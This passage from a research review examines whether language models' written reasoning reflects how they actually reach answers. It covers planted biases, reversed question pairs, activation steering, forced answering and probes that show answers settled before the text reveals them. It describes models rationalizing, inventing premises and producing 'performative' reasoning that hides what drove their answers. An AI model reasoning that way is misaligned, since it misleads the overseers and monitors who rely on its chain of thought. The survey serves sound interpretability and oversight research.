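A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative α toward "no". As a control, random steering pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w often reversed originally correct answers, and did so more often than random steering for every model and task. Random steering also reversed many answers, but its reversal rate leveled off at around 50%, as expected if the model were guessing between two options. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, which random steering disturbed less.

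The reasoning before the reversed answers had two characteristic faults. One is an invented premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. In a sports question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. After steering toward "yes", it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and drew the conclusion that followed from it. The other fault is non-entailment, in which the conclusion does not follow from true premises. Gemma 2 2B restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and that papayas cost more, then called it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

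Many replies had both faults. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify the replies. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as having only invented premises, 40 as having only a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as having both. It labelled the other 5 as sound, which must be wrong because their answers were incorrect. On a second run, the classifier gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

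Steering might simply damage the model's ability to reason. Cox and colleagues argue against this because random directions should then work equally well, and because inventing a premise to fit a conclusion requires intact reasoning. The Messi response supports their argument. But more than half of the sampled responses had both faults, and such responses became more common with stronger steering, so damage probably accounts for part of the effect.

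Steering could also change the content of the reasoning, which then determines the answer in the normal way. Cox and colleagues argue against this by citing the replies with true premises, such as the one about limes, in which the answer changed although the reasoning still supported the original answer. This argument applies only to those replies. In the Messi reply, the false premise may well have led to the answer.

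They also concede that the steering may have directly changed the word the model gave as its final answer, because they steered at every position, including that one. This could have produced the reply about limes even if no answer had been fixed in advance. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would show whether it did, but they left that to future work.

The results were weaker for a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and on every task, steering reversed barely more answers than random directions did.

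Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, looked for a similar early answer to the car wash puzzle. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle output "walk" in 15 of 22 replies, including 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. For unrelated prompts, it output "walk" only 17% of the time. The samples are small, and the oracle might have identified the puzzle from the vectors and produced its own answer instead of detecting Qwen3-8B's.

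### Planted biases and reversed questions

In the best-known early demonstration of rationalization, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased prompts toward a particular answer, for example by making (A) the correct option in every worked example. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), these biases shifted the models' answers considerably, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. It justified the favored answer as if that answer followed from the content of the question. Jo cites a later study, from 2025, in which reasoning models mentioned a hint in only 25% to 39% of the cases where they had demonstrably used it.

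The models argued for wrong answers that they would not have given without the bias. This is stronger evidence of rationalization than their failure to mention the bias, which would not be enough by itself. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, they know it was a cause. However, the models did not state a verdict before reasoning, so the consistency account does not apply.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found rationalization without planting anything in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", on topics such as release dates, areas and locations. The correct answer is Yes to one question in each pair and No to the other, which avoids the main weakness of the 2023 tests. The models answered each question ten times and had to reason step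 by step before each answer.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type leaned toward Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

These conditions identify cases where a default answer seems to have overridden the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 6.54%. Reasoning models had much lower rates. DeepSeek R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 1.84% to 0.04% when it could first think for up to 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, its rate rose to 0.25%, partly because it invented reasons to answer questions it had previously declined for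 lack of information.

In one example, the two questions were whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one reply it correctly noted that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered No to the second in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing in one reply that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of each other.

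Reversing a question might instead change which facts the model recalls. This could explain many of the pairs, since in a typical model about half of them differed only in the facts cited, such as two release dates for the same film. In about 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, which a difference in recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not definitively established the direction of causation.

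The paper also estimates that about 2% of its questions remain ambiguous despite filtering. Several models have rates below that, so the lowest figures are hard to interpret. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain GPT-4o-mini's rate, which was still 12.81% when the model could answer "N/A".

Llama 3.1 70B, which had no instruction training, had a higher rate (3.25%) than the instruction-trained Llama 3.3 70B (2.09%), so the habit does not come only from training a model to be a helpful assistant. But Llama 3.1's prompt included worked examples written by Llama 3.3, and the model may have picked up the habit from them.

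A second experiment used problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. On one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed after "careful examination" that there was no solution for any n of 2 or more. In a new session, it called this step invalid. The final answer was correct, so a model can use a claim it rejects elsewhere to support a true conclusion as well as a false one.

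Arcuschin and colleagues list several later attempts to reduce such behavior. Turpin and colleagues (2025) trained models to mention what had influenced them, which cut undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on reversed questions, which made the models' reasoning a better guide to their behavior and raised monitoring accuracy by 35 percentage points.

### A visible verdict and an internal answer

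Replacing a verdict token would be a precise intervention because it leaves the model's processing of the question unchanged. Shkolnikov's sampled choices come close to this and had a very large effect, but the choices were arbitrary. Sadi and colleagues used false statements, but they replaced facts rather than verdicts, and their models seldom knew the truth. The evidence that a visible "No" causes a model to state a false factorization it would otherwise reject is therefore indirect. Villuri and colleagues also found that judge models sometimes end with the opposite of their opening verdict, so the effect is not absolute.

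The evidence on internal answers comes closer to showing that a fixed answer causes the explanation that follows. Steering made models assert false premises to support a false conclusion before they had stated an answer. But the intervention was much cruder. It acted on every word of the reply, often made the reasoning incoherent, and has worked only in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

The two causes could well operate together in an answer-first reply, with an internal bias producing the verdict and the verdict then reinforcing the bias. To separate them, researchers could insert "No" as the first word of the reply, steer the model toward "Yes" only at the question's token positions, and see which answer the explanation supports.

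## When the answer is settled during written reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers can work out the answer before stating it. But it could still settle on an answer in the first few sentences of its reasoning and use the rest to defend it, in which case reasoning first would hide premature commitment without preventing it. As the previous section described, Cox and colleagues used probes and steering to look for answers that models had fixed before writing anything. Other researchers have tracked the answer through the reasoning to see when it stops changing.

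### Predictable, settled and premature answers

An answer is predictable if researchers can tell from the model's activations what it will be. It is settled if nothing the model writes afterward would change it. It is premature if it was settled before the model had done the computation the question requires.

A reasoning model asked for the capital of France may write several sentences before it answers "Paris". It probably settled on that answer from the start, but the answer was not premature, because the question only required recalling a name. If a model settled on "not prime" for 10733, which is prime, before trying any division, the answer would be premature. The same answer for 10731 would be just as premature, even though it is correct.

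Researchers can sometimes read information from a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on a 7-billion-parameter model that was adding numbers. The probes could read the carries from one column to the next. Dalton then copied activations between pairs of problems that differed in a single carry, which should have changed one digit of the answer. In 64 test pairs, this never produced the expected answer. A second method, which learned what part of the activations to copy, succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. Either the model does not rely on the information the probes found, or the interventions missed where it does.

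### Cutting the reasoning short

In forced answering, researchers cut the reasoning off at some point and make the model answer at once. Lanham and colleagues introduced the test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If the reasoning consists of the sentences r₁ to rₙ, the test collects one answer after each sentence:

A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ,

where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning and Aₙ the answer after all of it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls such a series an answer trajectory. If Aᵢ already equals Aₙ for a small i, the later sentences may have made no difference.

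Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged four sentences. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Answers forced partway through the reasoning on AQuA seldom matched the final answer until the last two sentences.

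The science answers were settled early, but most of them were right. Without reasoning, the model scored between 82% and 96% on those three sets, and reasoning added less than three percentage points. On AQuA, it scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it. The model therefore relied most on its reasoning where reasoning improved its score most.

Across all eight sets, however, there was little correlation between how often reasoning changed the answer and how much it raised accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning changed the answer more often than on any set except AQuA, yet accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%. The model must have lost nearly as many correct answers as it gained. An answer that changes during the reasoning is not premature, but the change does not necessarily improve it.

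### The point after which the leading answer stays ahead

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, proposed a finer measure for questions with two answers. At each token t of the reasoning, they calculated

δₜ = log p("yes" verdict | text so far) − log p("no" verdict | text so far).

If δₜ is positive, "yes" is ahead. The commitment time is the first point at which the model's eventual answer is ahead by at least 2, which gives it about 88% of the probability, and after which it stays ahead until it appears in the text. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the answer's appearance.

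The tests used the small model Qwen3-4B and simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write a few lines before its verdict. In three versions of the task, it gave its verdict after 41 to 54 tokens, and by this measure its answer was settled an average of 17 to 20 tokens earlier. That is a little more than halfway through, possibly after the model had done the arithmetic.

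In a fourth version, the model was asked whether a + b is greater than c + d. The lead averaged 31 tokens out of about 37, so the answer usually stopped changing almost at once. Accuracy was 84%, against 100% on the other three versions. In the eight cases where the model committed to a wrong answer, the lead averaged only 19 tokens. The wrong answers therefore settled later than the right ones, so premature commitment doesn't seem to explain the lower accuracy.

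This measure depends on hindsight. If the eventual answer is clearly ahead just before it appears, there is always some point after which it stayed ahead. A positive lead at that point does not show that the answer could no longer have changed, because researchers see only the one continuation the model wrote. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* also reports that steering the activations could shift δ without reliably changing the answer.

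### Forced answers that the model would have changed

Whether an answer is settled depends on what the model would write next, so one can test it by letting the model continue several times from the same point. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. They compared two probabilities at each point:

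- c, the probability that the answer is correct if the model has to stop now;
- f, the probability that the answer is correct if the model carries on to the end.

Stopping improves accuracy only if the chance that the current answer is correct (c) is greater than the chance that the final answer would be correct if the model continued (f). For example, if f is 50% for two replies, but c is 75% for one and 25% for the other, the model should stop in the first case and continue in the second.

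In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the model usually kept a correct answer once it had reached one. They found 379 points in its reasoning where it answered correctly when made to answer immediately, and generated four continuations from each. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of these points, and most of the exceptions came from a few problems. Averaged over all 379 points, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

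They then inserted a sentence at 90 of these points saying that the model had made an error and that the answer was a specific wrong number. When forced to answer immediately, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the inserted number 64.4% of the time. But when it could continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the false sentence (94.4%). The forced answers alone would have suggested that the model had adopted the wrong answer.

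Forcing a model to answer before it finishes reasoning can also disrupt a calculation that was going well. According to *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), the instruction to answer seems to make the model answer immediately out of habit, skipping the remaining steps. In 30% of the failures examined, the model gave an intermediate result, such as a partial sum. When allowed to continue freely from the same point, it could still reach the correct answer.

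These results matter for how researchers define the moment of commitment. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to avoid unnecessary late reasoning, defines it as the first step after which a forced answer is correct, and labels every later step "performative". On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that guesses at random will be correct before its first step a quarter of the time. In those cases, all of its reasoning would count as performative, even if the model needed that reasoning to move from a guess to a stable answer.

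### Recall questions and hard science questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 school and university subjects and mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Throughout the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

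- a probe read the model's activations;
- forced answering made the model choose an option;
- a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and reported what answer it had reached, if any.

A simple probe that used one token at a time did little better than chance. The successful probe combined information from all the tokens so far, weighting some more than others.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor caught up only later. On the science questions, all three started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. Boppana and colleagues quantified this difference by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A gap near zero means the answer became available inside the model and in its text at about the same rate.

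| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between the two kinds of question was very large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's answers to the science questions were still settled somewhat before its text showed them.

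In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 replies to recall questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. One of these replies was to a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the text suggests uncertainty that the activations do not show.

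The probe's high confidence did not always last. One question was about the output, in Python 3, of a line written in the style of Python 2. The probe soon predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. A researcher who stopped there would have recorded a wrong answer as final. At step 38 the reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer.

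Boppana and colleagues also measured how early stopping affects accuracy and token use. When they took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half the tokens. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science questions. Most of the early answers to recall questions were therefore as good as the final ones, so they were not premature, and most of the reasoning that followed was unnecessary.

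### Settling halfway through a necessary calculation

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept only replies in which the model was wrong without reasoning and became much more confident in its final answer with reasoning. They forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model tended to settle on its answer in one step.

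How early the answer was settled depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 3B reached its answers more gradually on grade-school mathematics. After the first step, it could give the correct answer to fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually solved.

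Before the decisive sentence, gpt-oss-20b often held one or more other answers, with an average confidence of 0.69, and later dropped them. After that sentence, it almost always kept its final answer, although it continued to write sentences that questioned or rechecked it. Reasoning seems to have worked as it should in these replies, since the model tried other answers before settling on one, but the model then wrote more than it needed to.

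Scalena and colleagues tested this by changing numbers in the reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics contest. When they kept only the text up to the decisive sentence and altered 20% of its numbers, gpt-oss-20b gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the full text and altered 20% of the numbers after that sentence, it gave its original answer in 95%. When they altered half of the numbers instead, the rates fell to 27% and 72%.

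The earlier numbers clearly mattered more, but damaging half of the numbers in the later text still changed the answer in 28% of runs, possibly because the later text restates the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that when a model reads a completed chain of thought, it tends to copy any answer stated there instead of working through the steps again.

### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

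None of this shows that settling early does harm. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in the reasoning itself. They cut each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and forced the model to answer several times at each point. They measured confidence as the share of these answers that matched the model's final answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and position, which is 1 if confidence rises at every step. They called a reply prematurely confident if the correlation was below 0.4.

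OpenAI's o3-mini checked every statement in the reasoning for flaws such as misreadings, contradictions and unsupported conclusions. The table shows the average number of flaws per reply for two models with 32 billion parameters.

| Questions | Prematurely confident | Gradually confident |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
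| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference was large only on the common-sense questions, where it also held among replies with correct answers. Among those replies, with a slightly different threshold, 12.5% of the prematurely confident ones contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

The correlation measures whether confidence rises, not whether it starts high, so a reply whose forced answers jumped back and forth could also count as prematurely confident. The comparison also involves different questions, some of which may lead to both flat confidence and poor reasoning.

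The flaw count also has a problem, which the paper's main example illustrates. The question describes James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and asks what ideas James might not like. The model wrote that James would probably favor the option "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues present this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but rejecting an option James would favor is consistent with a question about what James would not like.

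### Training a model to become confident gradually

Gai and colleagues then trained models to avoid early confidence, which is closer to a causal test. They started from a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to each question and a program scores them. Each reply's advantage A is the difference between its score and the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely.

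The new method also forces ten answers at each of six points in the reasoning, at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. If cₖ is the share of correct answers at point k, the method changes the advantage to

A′ = A − η(0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆),

where η sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose η is 1. If the share of correct answers rises evenly from 0 to 1, the reply gains 0.7. If the model would have answered correctly at the first three points but not at the last three, the reply loses 0.9. If every forced answer is correct from the start, the terms cancel and nothing changes. The method therefore does not directly punish a model for having the right answer all along, but such a reply misses the bonus that a gradual one receives.

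The largest gain came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 as (467 + 524) − 55. On a hard version with four numbers, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 19.1% of the puzzles after ordinary training and 61.1% after the new training. The share of replies with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

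Ordinary training may have gone unusually badly on the hard version. The model trained that way solved only 24.0% of the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each, so it seems to have repeated much the same attempts. The new method also rewards agreement with the correct answer, whereas the link between early confidence and flaws was based on agreement with the model's own final answer. A reply that ends wrong can therefore earn credit for having been on the right track, which is unrelated to early confidence.

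To separate the two effects, Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to replies with correct final answers. Accuracy on the hard version still rose by 24 points, compared with 42 for the full method. This is the study's best evidence that discouraging early answers helps, at least on puzzles that a model can rarely solve immediately.

The gains on mathematics contests were smaller. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 64 attempts, up from 11. On another 30-problem contest, the number rose from three to five. On a larger set of hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 32.2% to 35.1% in single attempts. That model also became somewhat more likely to mention a misleading hint that the researchers had added to a question, doing so in 22.2% of replies on AIME, up from 15.2%.

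### Wrong options in questions about images

In *The Image Still Has a Say* (October 2026), Pan, Xu and Shen examined mistakes on multiple-choice questions about pictures. They measured how strongly Qwen2.5-VL-7B favored each option before its reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was the model's top choice by the midpoint and remained so to the end.

Pan and colleagues measured this only for errors, so it is unclear whether wrong answers settle earlier than right ones. Two thirds of the errors settled after the midpoint. The averages suggest that many of the wrong answers were not fixed before the reasoning began. At the start, the correct option was slightly ahead, with a probability of 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong option. After the first quarter, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead. On average, the early reasoning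 led the model away from the correct answer. Hoque and Hossain had suspected something similar when their image model made fewer errors by answering first.

Pan and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated image and measured how much the probability of each option fell. At the end of the reasoning, the original picture still added 0.074 to the probability of the correct option and only 0.015 to that of the wrong one, but the model chose the wrong option anyway.

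They then left the reasoning unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the picture while it wrote its final answer. This raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and task, by 2.6 points on average. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shift corrected between 7% and 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made 1% to 3% of the correct ones wrong. Some errors therefore occurred because the model gave the text too much weight, even though it still had evidence for the right answer.

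### The car wash puzzle with reasoning on

Reasoning before answering did little to help on the car wash puzzle, in which the car has to be at the car wash. Jo tested Qwen3-8B with five prompts, each with reasoning mode on and off, and randomly sampled 20 replies in each condition. The model wrongly recommended walking in 85% to 100% of replies in every condition. Averaged over the prompts, the error rate was 95% without reasoning mode and 89% with it.

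Jo almost reported a different result. The first run limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and with reasoning on, the error rate seemed to fall as low as 45% for one prompt. But 35 of those replies contained no recommendation, so the scoring did not count them as wrong, and 31 of the 35 had run out of tokens while still reasoning. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, no reply was cut off and the apparent benefit almost disappeared.

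The STAR template had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 solve the puzzle, but this model was wrong every time it was given the template, with or without its reasoning mode. Telling it that the car was parked in the user's driveway did not help either. In one chain of thought, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort, briefly considered that the car might already be near the car wash, and moved on without settling where the car was.

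This pattern is consistent with the model choosing an answer early and then writing reasoning to support it. It is equally consistent with the model never retrieving the decisive fact, in which case it would reach the same conclusion however late it decided. Jo did not use forced answering to check when the recommendation became stable. As in the earlier car wash tests, all the replies concern one question, and here they also come from one small model.

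### A medical model that settled later and reasoned worse

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, found that a model settled on its answers later as its explanations got worse, which is evidence against early commitment being the main cause of false explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical explanations written by a larger DeepSeek model and tested it on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, but the share of reasoning steps that contained a factual error, as judged by another language model, rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinical experts who checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them also found an error rate about 13 percentage points higher after training.

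Jiang and colleagues examined whether the trained model chose an answer first and then invented support for it. They cut off the reasoning after each step and measured the probability the model gave to the option it eventually chose.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average step after which the answer stayed clearly ahead | 1.35 | 1.69 |
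| Lowest probability of the eventual answer during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Share of steps that corrected or revised something | 6.8% | 8.2% |

The trained model was less committed at the start by all four measures, so earlier commitment cannot explain the additional errors. It still settled on an answer early, after fewer than two of about seven steps, and may well have rationalized some of its answers, as the original model may have.

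A different form of rationalization did contribute to the errors. For 4.3% of the training examples, the DeepSeek model had been given the correct option and had written an explanation leading to it. When Jiang and colleagues left these examples out, the increase in errors on a set of 500 questions shrank by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points. Some of the increase apparently came from training the student on explanations written for a known answer, even though the student's own answers became less fixed in advance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rest of the increase arose because the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each detail right.

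### Telling early knowledge from an early guess

Boppana et al. and Gai et al. both found that larger models settle on an answer earlier. Boppana et al. attribute this to greater knowledge, while Gai et al. describe larger models as more prone to premature confidence. When a model has the right answer early, the timing alone is not enough to tell which description fits.

Comparing the accuracy of early and final answers is more informative, but the two accuracies can be equal for different reasons. The early answers may already be right, as with most of DeepSeek-R1's recall questions, or they may be wrong and the reasoning may fail to correct them. To distinguish these cases, one has to look separately at the questions the model first got wrong.

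*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did this for a model that predicts future events. Its forced answer matched its reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer only 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. When the researchers sampled many forced answers to such a question, the correct one was usually not among them. The study concludes that the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, in which case deciding later would not have helped.

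An early guess is harmful only if the model could have found a better answer by keeping the question open. Researchers could test this by having a model reason through the same question many times and comparing the attempts in which it settled early with those in which it settled late. This would remove differences between questions in difficulty and in what the model knows, which Gai and colleagues' comparison of flaws did not do. Researchers could also sample several continuations from each point in the reasoning to see whether the model had settled on an early answer or would only give it as a best guess if interrupted. If the late attempts were correct more often, settling early probably made the model miss some answers it could have found.
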